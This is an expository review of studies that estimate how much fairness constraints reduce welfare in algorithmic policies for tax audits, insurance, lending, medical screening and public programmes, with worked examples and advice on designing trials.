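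Adriaensen and colleagues specify how often the biased labels are wrong in each group instead of imposing equal selection rates. They then train a classifier whose predictions would match the biased labels if those errors were added. It achieved a higher F1 score on the students' actual results than methods that aim for equal rates, although those methods appeared better on the biased labels. *ABCFair (2024)* reports a similar reversal on school data with two sets of labels, where greater fairness lowered accuracy on the biased labels and raised it on the unbiased ones.

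The method of Adriaensen and colleagues also works when the groups truly differ. In simulations of this case, it removed only the part of the gap due to bias, while constraints on selection rates removed the whole gap. It was most accurate when the assumed error rate equalled the true one, although small mistakes in the assumed rate did little harm. But an analyst can't learn the error rates and the classifier together from biased labels alone, because several combinations fit the labels equally well. The error rates must come from background knowledge or from a sample with both biased and true labels.

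In a simulation, the researcher chooses the error in the recorded outcome. A job centre would have to measure it by following up a sample of men and women who did and did not take the course, and counting the work that its records miss. If women's true gains were well above 1.3 times the recorded ones, equal rates would be better than the current policy, but correcting the estimates would be better still.

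Such follow-ups use money that could pay for more records. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples? (2026)* analyses a related choice in policy learning, where the decision maker has only an imperfect proxy for a hard-to-observe characteristic that influences treatment effects. Better measurement is worth paying for when the characteristic matters enough and the spending improves the proxy enough. Otherwise, the money should go to a larger sample. The analysis does not cover fairness or errors in the outcome. The case for measurement is stronger in one respect when the outcome is biased, because a larger sample would only make estimates of the wrong effects more precise.

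## What studies on records of real decisions found

To estimate how much fairness constraints reduce a policy's benefits outside a simulation, researchers use records of past decisions to work out what other policies would have achieved. They have to predict, assume or construct any outcomes missing from the records. Published estimates of the loss range from almost nothing, when choosing people for public services, to more than four-fifths of the revenue from tax audits.

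### An insurer's revenue, partly constructed

Bian and colleagues studied 18,276 Belgian motor insurance policies, 28% of them held by women. The action is to classify a customer as low-risk or high-risk, and the sensitive attribute is sex. The value is the insurer's revenue, defined as the premium minus the customer's claims. The claims are real, but the data contain no premiums, so the researchers constructed them with the formula

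min(500 × coverage plan + 100 × number of claims / time insured + 20 × gender, 5,000).

With gender coded as 1 for men, a man pays 20 more than a woman with the same plan and claims.

| Policy | Estimated value | Action unfairness | Outcome unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Method of Bian and colleagues | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Action fairness only | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
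| Outcome fairness only | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Both, adapted from Viviano and Bradic | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

These figures use blindness and the matching person-level definition of outcome fairness. Under counterfactual fairness, the four fair policies have values between −10.18 and −10.40.

Bian and colleagues describe the value under their method as similar to that of the best policy, which is unrestricted. Their method's value is −10.16, which is 0.78 lower than the unrestricted policy's −9.38. The other three fair policies in the table are 0.79 to 0.96 lower, so all four are much closer to one another than to the unrestricted policy. If −10.16 counts as similar to −9.38, then so does the −10.17 of the next-best fair policy. The new method has low scores on both kinds of unfairness, but so does the policy that enforces only outcome fairness, although its value is 0.18 lower than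 the new method's.

It is harder to judge whether 0.78 is a small loss. A percentage of a negative total means little, and the paper does not report the value of giving every customer the same label, which is needed to calculate the gain from targeting. Bian and colleagues also define the customer's welfare as the negative of the insurer's revenue, so customers gain whatever the insurer loses and there is no overall loss of welfare.

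A more serious problem is that the premium formula has no term for the risk class. Relabelling a customer would leave the premium unchanged and is unlikely to change how much they claim, so the estimated effect of the label must come mostly from something else. The researchers labelled customers as high-risk if they scored above 5 on the bonus-malus scale, which runs from 0 to 22 and rises with risk. Because the covariates don't include that score, customers with the same covariates but different labels also have different scores and probably different claims, and the regression attributes the difference in claims to the label. The loss of 0.78 may therefore reflect how claims vary with bonus-malus scores rather than what an insurer would lose by classifying its customers more fairly.

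### Small losses near the cut-off

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) covers four programmes with a fixed number of places. One offers mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail in Johnson County, Kansas. Another supports 10,000 pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador. The third inspects housing in San Jose, California, and the fourth, which is hypothetical, helps 1,000 school projects that might miss their crowdfunding goals.

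Their fairness requirement is equal recall, meaning that people who turn out to need help have the same chance of being selected whichever group they belong to. To achieve it, they ranked the members of each group by predicted risk and calculated, for each person, the share of the group's need the programme would cover by selecting everyone down to that person. They then merged the groups into one list, with the smallest shares first, and filled the places from the top. This gave each group its own risk threshold. They set the thresholds on one period's data and tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to.

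Value here means precision, the share of selected people who had the predicted problem. Without the requirement, recall differed widely between groups. It was 50% higher for White people than for others in the jail data, and the disparity reached 250% among the Salvadoran pupils. Separate thresholds greatly reduced these gaps, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes. That limit is more informative than the p-values for the changes, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 and show only that the data could not distinguish the changes from zero.

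That loss is small even as a share of the gain from targeting. In the jail data, 12% of the population had the predicted outcome, and the model's precision was more than four times as high. The model therefore beat a lottery by at least 36 percentage points, so a one-point loss is less than 3% of the gain. In the crowdfunding data, about a third of projects miss their goal, and the rate was roughly twice as high among those the model selected, so a one-point loss is again about 3% of the gain.

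Equalising recall changes few decisions, and the people who lose places have similar risks to those who gain them. Suppose it moves 50 of the 500 outreach places from people with a 50% risk of returning to jail to people with a 46% risk. The programme then reaches two fewer people who would have returned, and precision falls by 0.4 points. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses where places are less scarce, or where the records predict need much less accurately in one group. But in the jail data, precision stayed essentially the same for every number of places they tried.

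Precision measures how well a programme finds people in need, not how much it helps them. The jail, school and crowdfunding records show what happened to people and projects without the planned help, but not what the help would have changed. Suppose outreach prevents a fifth of returns to jail in the group that gives up the 50 places and a tenth in the group that receives them. Moving the places then lowers the number of returns they prevent from 5 to 2.3, although precision barely changes. If the two effects were reversed, the move would raise the number from 2.5 to 4.6.

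Medical researchers have found a similar pattern when they leave race out of risk estimates. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) compared risk models with and without race and ethnicity. Leaving them out made the estimates substantially less accurate but clinical decisions only modestly worse. The vast majority of people received the same recommendation from both models, and the rest were close to the point where screening is barely worthwhile.

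A wrong recommendation can matter little, as the 1.5% screening threshold mentioned earlier shows. If a race-blind model puts the risk of 1,000 patients at 1.4% when it is really 1.8%, none of them gets screened and 18 cases go undetected. But the burden of screening them all would have offset the benefit of detecting 15 cases, so the net loss is equivalent to three cases. Patients with a risk of 10% get screened whether or not the model uses race.

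*Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues from the opposite side that an additional covariate never lowers the best achievable well-being of patients, and raises it whenever it changes the best care for some of them. The two positions are compatible, since the disagreement is about whether a small improvement justifies using race, which depends partly on the other effects of using it. Coots and colleagues mention the concern that using race encourages a racialised view of medicine.

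Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, extended the analysis to cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, using a national health survey and a lung screening trial. They note that race-aware models may help more when doctors have to ration care, which fits the earlier point that individual choice matters more when places are limited.

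These clinical results depend heavily on modelling. In the 2025 study, the researchers assumed that the race-aware models gave accurate risks, derived the race-blind predictions from those same models, and used a simple function for the benefits and harms. The true gain from using race is even smaller if the race-aware models exaggerate the differences between groups, but may be larger if they miss real differences.

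### Large losses in tax audits

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) reported the largest losses in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, a study of how the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could choose which taxpayers to audit. They used about 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014. Because the taxpayers were selected at random, the results show how much underreported tax audits would find across the whole population, rather than only among people the IRS already suspected.

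The groups are ten equal-sized income bands, and the value is the underreported tax that audits detect. Each policy audits the 0.644% of taxpayers whom a model ranks highest. Most of the models predict the probability that a taxpayer has underreported by more than $200. The changes in the table are calculated from the published revenues.

| Model and requirement | Revenue ($ billion) | Change |
|---|---|---|
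| Predicts probability, no requirement | 3.05 | – |
| Audit rates may not fall as income rises | 3.00 | −2% |
| Equal audit rates | 2.75 | −10% |
| Equal audit rates among people who underreported | 0.69 | −77% |
| Equal audit rates among people who underreported, and among those who did not | 0.53 | −83% |
| Predicts amount, no requirement | 10.22 | +235% |

The last row affects how to read the others because the first model was not designed to maximize revenue. It ranks people by how likely they are to have underreported, not by how much. A model that predicts the amount detects more than three times as much. It also selects people with higher incomes for audit more often, so it nearly meets the requirement in the second row without any constraint. With this model, there is largely no conflict between raising revenue and meeting that fairness requirement.

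The loss from equal audit rates could be well above 10%, much more than the table suggests. Black and colleagues did not combine equal rates with the model that predicts amounts. That model concentrates audits on people with high incomes, so equal rates would move many audits to people with less unpaid tax.

The losses of 77% and 83%, by contrast, probably exaggerate the cost of those requirements. A lottery would meet both, because everyone would have the same chance of an audit. It would detect more than $0.53 billion if auditing every taxpayer would uncover more than about $82 billion a year. The estimated annual tax gap is $440 billion, although these audits would miss part of that. If the lottery would detect more, the constrained model is not the best policy that meets the requirement, and part of the 83% loss comes from the method. The researchers imposed fairness while training the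 model and selected the top 0.644% only afterwards. They point out that this selection broke the requirements, so even the policy meant to equalize audit rates did not do so.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, also found that the target matters more than the constraint. They estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it does not record race. The range is wide because the researchers had to infer race from names and neighbourhoods. Part of the disparity arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers paid through the tax system. The table shows audit rates among these claimants when 1.45% of them are audited, as in practice.

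| How claimants are selected | Black claimants | Other claimants | Average underreporting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Selecting audits with a model that predicts overclaimed credits closely reproduces the actual racial disparity in audit rates. A model that predicts all underreported tax finds 71% more per audit but reverses the disparity, with other claimants audited almost four times as often as Black claimants. The largest underreported amounts come from people with business income who report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

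### When some people cost more to treat

Both tax studies hold the number of audits fixed. If the agency has a fixed budget instead, revenue and fairness can conflict again. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The switch to total underreporting would raise the share of such audits from 3% to 93%. The average audit would then cost about $345 instead of $33, and each dollar spent on audits would uncover about $29 instead of $178.

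Black and colleagues found the same reversal across all incomes. With a budget of $125 million, the policy with the highest return per dollar selects almost only low-income taxpayers, because audits in the top income band can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones. Part of this difference is a policy choice, since the IRS audits many low-income people by letter and treats a missing reply as an admission.

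This result depends on how researchers measure costs and returns. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) used the agency's internal accounts and enforcement logs and found that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth of incomes raises more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. Black and colleagues counted only the examiners' time on each case, leaving out overheads and appeals, which may explain some of the disagreement. By the later estimates, shifting audits towards high incomes would raise revenue even with a fixed budget.

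Costs also cause the conflict in *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2024), which considers a hypothetical programme that offers free rides to court for clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. Missing a court date can lead to arrest and jail. The policy that produces the most court appearances ranks clients by the effect of a ride per dollar, so it favours people who live near the courthouse. Vietnamese clients tend to live further away than White clients. With a budget of $50,000 a year, this policy would spend $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client.

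The data cover 65,193 court dates but record no rides. The researchers used earlier cases to predict each client's chance of appearing without a ride, and assumed that everyone who gets a ride appears. If rides worked half as well for everybody, the ranking would stay the same and all gains and losses would halve. If they worked less well for one group, the ranking would be wrong. In an earlier version of the paper, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues (2021) mention research suggesting that untargeted rides may not improve appearance rates at all.

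To show what would be lost under equal spending, the researchers used a synthetic population of 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients. Each client has a 75% chance of appearing in court without a ride, and Black clients live further from court on average. A simplified version, in which a ride costs $10 for every White client and $20 for every Black client, illustrates the rough sizes involved.

| Policy with a budget of $50,000 | Rides for White clients | Rides for Black clients | Extra appearances |
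|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | 5,000 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Equal spending | 2,500 | 1,250 | 938 |
| Equal treatment rates | 1,667 | 1,667 | 833 |

Requiring equal spending loses a quarter of the extra appearances, and requiring equal treatment rates loses a third, leaving 833. A lottery would also produce 833, so equal rates eliminate the whole gain from targeting here, and equal spending eliminates three-quarters of it. The two requirements are the same when everyone costs the same to treat, but here a programme that spends equally still gives White clients twice as many rides.

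Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then asked 297 Americans which of five policies they preferred, ranging from more spending on White clients to more spending on Black clients. The vast majority accepted fewer court appearances so that more would be spent on Black clients than under the most effective policy. Democrats and Republicans both chose close to equal spending on average, but answers varied widely within each party. The researchers conclude that policymakers should find out what trade-offs people would accept in each case, instead of imposing one fairness rule everywhere. The respondents were judging a hypothetical programme, so their answers may not carry over to audits or medical care.

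### What records of past decisions cannot show

The studies differ greatly in how much of the outcome they observed.

| Study | Outcome without the action | Outcome with the action |
|---|---|---|
| Rodolfa and colleagues | Mostly recorded | Unknown |
| Chohlas-Wood and colleagues | Predicted | Assumed |
| Coots and colleagues (2025) | Predicted risk, assumed harm | Predicted risk, assumed benefit |
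| Black and colleagues; Elzayn and colleagues | Known: no tax recovered | Recorded in random audits |

Tax audits are unusual because an audit that never takes place recovers nothing. A random audit therefore shows the entire effect of auditing that person, apart from any influence on what people report in future. However, Black and colleagues cite evidence that random audits miss some evasion by people with high incomes.

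In most other settings, unrecorded differences between treated and untreated people can make fairness constraints appear to reduce welfare when they don't. Suppose a training course adds one month of work for everybody but costs the equivalent of two. The best policy enrols nobody, which treats men and women alike. Now suppose caseworkers enrolled men at random but chose women who would have worked two months more than other women even without the course. In the records, the course appears to add three months for women and one for men. The best policy then appears to be enrolling all women and no men, and requiring equal treatment rates appears to eliminate that policy's whole gain. Different choices by the caseworkers could also hide a real loss of welfare. More records would not correct the error, because it comes from how caseworkers chose who received the course.

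Estimates for small groups are also unreliable. In the entrepreneurship data described earlier, the programme admitted 50 women and turned down 39, so even the average effect for women has a standard error of about nine percentage points. A policy that depends on women's interview scores or schools relies on even fewer cases. Rodolfa and colleagues had this problem when they chose the best model for each group separately. For Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the jail data, the chosen model looked better than it was. The programme in that study then reserved too few places for them, and the disparity remained. Choosing models separately did as well as using a single shared model only once the Hispanic share exceeded 20%.

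Evaluating a policy with the same estimates that selected it also distorts the comparison. Suppose a treatment has no effect on anyone, and the estimates for men and for women with the same covariates each have a standard error of one month. Treating everyone with a positive estimate appears to gain 0.40 months per person. A blind policy uses the average of the two estimates, which has a standard error of 0.71 months if the groups are equally large, so it appears to gain only 0.28. The blind policy therefore appears to lose 0.12 months per person, although the true difference is zero. Bian and colleagues estimated the value of their insurance policies with the regression that had selected them, which favours the unrestricted policy in this way. Evaluating the policies on a separate sample removes this advantage, but with few records the measured loss may then be too low, as in the job centre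 example with 200 records.

Selective publication can also make small losses look more common than they are. Rodolfa and colleagues present their four programmes as counterexamples to the belief that fairness always requires a large sacrifice. Four cases are enough to refute that belief, but they do not show how common small losses are. If the loss were small in half of all applications, and researchers published four-fifths of those cases but only a fifth of the others, 80% of published studies would report a small loss. Researchers who propose a new fair method also have a reason to choose data on which it performs well.

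Some published studies do report large losses from fairness constraints, including the power plant study described earlier and some papers that criticise standard constraints, such as the work on tax audits. But there is no list of the comparisons that researchers ran and left unpublished, so nobody can use the published ones to estimate how often the losses are small.

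## What changes when a policy is put into use

A simulated policy treats exactly the people it selects. In practice, an agency usually makes an offer or a recommendation, and people may decline it or staff may overrule it. Offices also run out of places, and applicants react to earlier decisions. Each of these can increase or reduce the welfare lost to a fairness constraint.

### When people or staff do not follow the recommendation

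In *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Zhou (2023) studies policies that control recommendations instead of treatment. If a recommendation affects people only by changing whether they get the treatment, its effect on a person is the increase in their chance of treatment multiplied by the treatment effect. If that increase were halved for everyone, requiring equal recommendation rates would still lose the same share of the policy's welfare gain.

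Differences in how groups respond matter more. Suppose a course adds one month of work for everyone who attends. Half of the unemployed are women, and 80% of men but only 40% of women attend when invited. Inviting everyone adds 0.6 months per person and gives both groups the same invitation rate, but twice as many men as women attend. To equalise attendance, the job centre would have to stop inviting half of the men. The gain would then fall to 0.4 months per person, and no woman would be better off.

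Requiring equal attendance loses a third of the gain, even though the best policy invites everyone and the targeting gain is therefore zero. The targeting gain limits the welfare loss from a fairness constraint only if a uniform policy satisfies that constraint, and here inviting everyone leads to unequal attendance.

This loss depends on what else the centre can do. If phone calls raised women's attendance to 80%, attendance would be equal and the gain would rise to 0.8 months, before the cost of the calls. *Mind the Gap*, the current version of Zhou's paper, recommends this kind of remedy after examining a San Francisco trial of text messages reminding people to complete an interview they needed to keep their food assistance. Among the people a targeted policy would select, the estimated benefit of the interview was broadly similar for white and nonwhite people, but white people responded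 more to the reminder. Benefit and responsiveness were also more closely related among white recipients (a rank correlation of 0.68) than among nonwhite recipients (0.45). A policy that targets the effect of the reminder therefore selects people partly for how readily they respond to it.

In an invented example in the same paper, one covariate affects how people respond but not how much they benefit, as distance from a clinic might. Leaving it out reduces the disparity in encouragement from 0.123 to 0.009 and lowers the policy value by only 1.4%.

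Staff discretion can have a similar effect. Zhou's main case study concerns people released before trial in Cook County, Illinois. A decision matrix based on two risk scores recommends whether to supervise them, for example with electronic monitoring, but a judge decides. Judges often ordered supervision when the matrix had not recommended it. They also responded more strongly to recommendations for some groups than for others, even where the estimated effect of supervision was the same. Equal recommendation rates would therefore not ensure equal rates of supervision.

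Zhou "arbitrarily" assigned a cost of 100 to each failure to appear in court and 20 to each person supervised, so supervision is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a missed court date by at least 20 percentage points. For race, policies with more equal supervision rates greatly reduced the disparity at little extra cost. In the plotted results, the total cost per person stays between roughly 17.1 and 17.3. Gender disparity had much less room for improvement. A change of about 1% in the total may still be a large share of the reduction that targeting achieves, since the total includes the cost of failures to appear that no supervision policy would prevent. Zhou calls the analysis exploratory, partly because judges probably relied on information missing from the data.

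The later version looks for a better decision matrix while keeping the share of people recommended for stricter supervision at about 18%, the same as under the existing matrix. Minimising cost with no fairness requirement lowered the worst-case disparity from 0.057 to 0.025. Agencies usually replace a rule that nobody has optimised, so a new rule may improve both fairness and welfare.

These calculations assume that judges would respond to new recommendations as they did to the old ones, which is most plausible for small changes. If judges instead started to overrule the recommendations that a fairness rule had changed, they could undo both the loss of welfare and the progress towards equal rates. If they overruled only the changes that reduced welfare the most, they would undo a larger share of the loss than of the progress, because the last steps towards equal rates reduce welfare the most.

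### Running out of invitations or places

Fixed capacity can increase or reduce the welfare lost to a fairness requirement, depending on what runs out. The table shows gains in months per unemployed person for the earlier course example, in which 80% of invited men and 40% of invited women attend and everyone who attends gains one month.

| Limit | Best policy | Equal invitation rates | Equal attendance rates |
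|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Invitations for half of the people | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Places for 40% of the people | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Requiring equal invitation rates for men and women does not reduce the gain when invitations are unlimited, but reduces it by a quarter when the centre can invite only half of the people. Under that limit, the best policy without the requirement invites only men, because they are more likely to attend. Moving an invitation from a man to a woman gives her an average of 0.4 more months but gives him 0.8 fewer.

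If places are limited but invitations are not, neither requirement reduces the total gain, although equal attendance reduced it by a third when places were unlimited. The centre can keep inviting people until the course is full, and each place adds one month whoever takes it. If men and women gained different amounts from attending, the limit on places would create a conflict again. Simulations that let everyone attend, like the Swiss study described earlier, leave out both effects.

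### When decisions change the applicants

Decisions can also change the people the agency will make decisions about next. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied one round of this feedback, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. A borrower's score rose by 75 points after repayment and fell by 150 after default. A loan therefore raised the expected score if the chance of repayment was above 67%.

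A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%. Loans to people with a repayment chance between 67% and 80% lose the bank money but help the borrowers on average. In the simulation, equal lending rates led the bank to lend to Black borrowers below this range, which lowered their average score. Black people made up 18% of the population, so the common lending rate stayed close to the white rate, and the Black rate had to change more.

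When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a repaid loan, the bank needed at least a 91% chance of repayment to break even. Equal lending rates then no longer lowered Black borrowers' average score, because the bank's caution left more room to lend to people who would benefit. The same fairness rule can therefore harm the group it is meant to protect or leave it unharmed, depending on the lender's margins, and bank profit alone would not reveal the difference. Liu and colleagues also assumed that a rejection leaves a person's score unchanged, so their model may understate the harm of lending too little.

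Longer simulations also raise the question of whether fairness should hold in each round or over the whole run. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model to many rounds in *Fairness Is Not Static*. Srinivasan (2020), describing the software behind that work in *ML-fairness-gym*, explains that a lender can approve creditworthy applicants from both groups at equal rates in every round and still approve them at unequal rates overall. For example, suppose a lender approves 50% of creditworthy applicants from each group in the first year and 90% in the second. If one group has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, the lender approves 80% of them overall. If the other group has 300 in the first year and 100 in the second, the lender approves 60%.

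In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) let applicants react to loan decisions. Their simulation contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on census data. Borrowers become wealthier when they repay loans. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently had more approvals. The table shows results, averaged over ten runs, for a learning method that takes these reactions into account.

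| What the lender maximises | Profit (millions) | Loss of profit | Final wealth gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | – | 1,181 |
| Profit, with a penalty on unequal approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 0.7% | 1,087 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the wealth gap | 4.91 | 35% | 47 |

The penalty on unequal approval soon had no effect because approval rates became nearly equal. But men started out wealthier and applied four times as often, so they received four times as many loans per person. The welfare loss in the second row therefore appears small mainly because the requirement changed so little. The penalty on the wealth gap continued to have an effect because the gap kept reopening.

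In the last row, the lender loses a third of its profit, which is a lot, though Palit and colleagues call the trade-off modest. The lost profit may overstate the loss to society, since profit does not count borrowers' gains. The simulation also leaves out the danger in Liu and colleagues' model, because a default does not make the borrower poorer. The learning method affected profit more than the fairness rule did. An ordinary method that ignored applicants' reactions earned only 1.1 million even without a fairness rule, so at least some of these policies were far from the best available.

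A policy can also change whether people apply and whether they try to improve. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who stop applying after repeated denials they see as unjust. If a fairness rule kept qualified people applying, it would reduce welfare less in the long run than a single round suggests. But easier approval could weaken people's incentive to improve. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a 2020 conference paper which found that fairness constraints help only when the "leg-up" from being accepted outweighs this loss of motivation.

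A fairness rule may also need to stay in force. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) models two groups that drift apart by chance even when neither has an advantage, and shows that a very small advantage can keep them apart. If real groups behave this way, reaching equal rates once is not enough, and any welfare loss from maintaining them will recur.

### Treating the same person repeatedly

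Some policies make a new decision about the same person every week. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) analyses a 12-week trial for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week an algorithm used the patient's reported pain and opioid use to choose between a short automated call, a longer recorded call and a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. Counsellors' time was scarce, and the algorithm had no fairness rule.

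Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite greater sensitivity to pain. An algorithm that relied on these reports might give them too few conversations with counsellors. Leaving ethnicity out of the algorithm would not solve this. The problem can also build up over time, because a patient's pain this week may depend on the call they received last week.

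Wang and colleagues make decisions counterfactually fair by estimating what each patient's whole history would have been in another group and learning a policy from the adjusted records. They prove that the policy's value approaches that of the best counterfactually fair policy as data accumulate, but this does not show how far the best fair policy falls short of the best unrestricted one. The method also assumes that the unexplained part of each report is added on, much like the fixed shifts in Bian and colleagues' simulation. The small welfare loss from counterfactual fairness in that simulation depended on those shifts.

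*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a person's rank within their own group and uses it to work out the history they would have had in the other group, in effect assuming that they would hold the same rank there. This allows the gap between groups to be larger at some ranks than at others, but nobody can check the assumption for an individual.

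Repeated decisions also produce new data. A lender learns whether people repay only if it approves them, so a group that it mostly rejects remains hard to assess. A fairness rule that makes the lender approve more of these people may lose it money at first but later help it identify those who will repay. One-step simulations miss this possible later benefit.

### What live tests have measured

Few studies have compared a fair policy with an unrestricted one in live use. The studies of tax audits, power plants and court rides only calculated what a fair policy would achieve. The opioid and reminder trials randomised people, but neither tested a fairness rule.

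*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik et al., 2019) reports a three-week test that LinkedIn ran in 2018 with hundreds of thousands of users of LinkedIn Recruiter, its tool for finding job candidates. Half of the users, chosen at random, saw the usual ranking, based on the predicted chance of a successful hire. The other half saw a ranking in which the share of women and men near the top matched their share among all candidates who met the search criteria.

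The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The number of messages that recruiters sent and the number that candidates accepted each changed by no more than about 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the new ranking for all Recruiter users.

The researchers had also simulated several fair rankings, and all of them scored lower on usefulness than the original. But the simulation treated the original scores as correct, so moving anyone out of score order counted as a loss. The live test instead measured how recruiters and candidates responded. *Fair ranking* (2022), a review of this field, also cites evidence that offline experiments do not always predict the results of live tests.

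LinkedIn's result is good evidence that the new ranking did not noticeably reduce messaging in the short run. It does not measure welfare, because the researchers did not report hires, pay or how long people stayed in their jobs. They also did not report accepted messages separately for women and men. Recruiters in both halves could contact the same candidates, so a candidate who accepted a message from a recruiter in one half might have become less available to recruiters in the other. Three weeks is also too short for the change to affect who applies for jobs or trains for them.

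### A trial that could measure the cost

A trial could randomly assign people to a constrained or an unrestricted policy, which would avoid the selection problems in past records. Both policies would need the same budget and objective. Researchers could add a third arm with a uniform policy, or a lottery if places are limited, to measure the gain from targeting and express the welfare loss from the constraint as a share of that gain. For each group, they should record the recommendation, the treatment people received and their later outcomes. They could then tell whether a small loss meant that the constraint did little harm or that staff had ignored the policy.

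Palit and colleagues object that measuring long-term harm in a live system means deploying rules one expects to fail. This is a strong argument against testing a policy known to be harmful. It is weaker when an agency is choosing between two acceptable policies and does not know which is better, since it will have to use one of them anyway.

The trial would also need enough people. Suppose a job centre's two policies disagree about 5% of applicants, who would work one month less on average under the constrained policy. Averaged over all applicants, the loss is 0.05 months. If months of work have a standard deviation of 4, a trial that randomises all applicants needs about 200,000 of them for an 80% chance of detecting this loss. But the 95% who get the same decision either way add only noise. The centre could compute both policies' decisions for each applicant and randomise only those on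 whom the policies disagree. It would then need about 500 such people, which would take about 10,000 applicants to find.

If the number of places is fixed, the centre could pair each person who would gain a place under the constrained policy with someone who would lose one, then choose at random which of the two gets the place. This would keep the course full while measuring the direct welfare loss from the constraint.

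To learn whether a policy discourages a whole community from applying, the agency would have to randomise entire offices, or introduce the constrained policy at different offices on random dates. Randomising individuals would not work, because people in both arms live in the same places. But randomising by office gives much less precise estimates. With 100 offices of 1,000 people each, and true office averages that vary with a standard deviation of half a month, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 months or more, six times the direct loss in the example. Adjusting for each office's earlier results would improve precision.

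The follow-up has to be long enough for feedback to appear. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) reports a lending simulation in which policies with different fairness tolerances reached similar utility within 50 steps, but lending and repayment rates differed greatly between groups during the first 20. An agency that ended its trial early would mistake this transition for the lasting result. The length of a step in a real system depends on how quickly people reapply, so the agency should measure outcomes several times instead of choosing one end date.

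If the policies keep learning during the trial, each should learn only from its own arm's records. Otherwise the unrestricted policy would also learn from the records of people whom the constrained policy accepted but it would have turned away, and the trial would overstate how much the fairness constraint reduces welfare in the long run.
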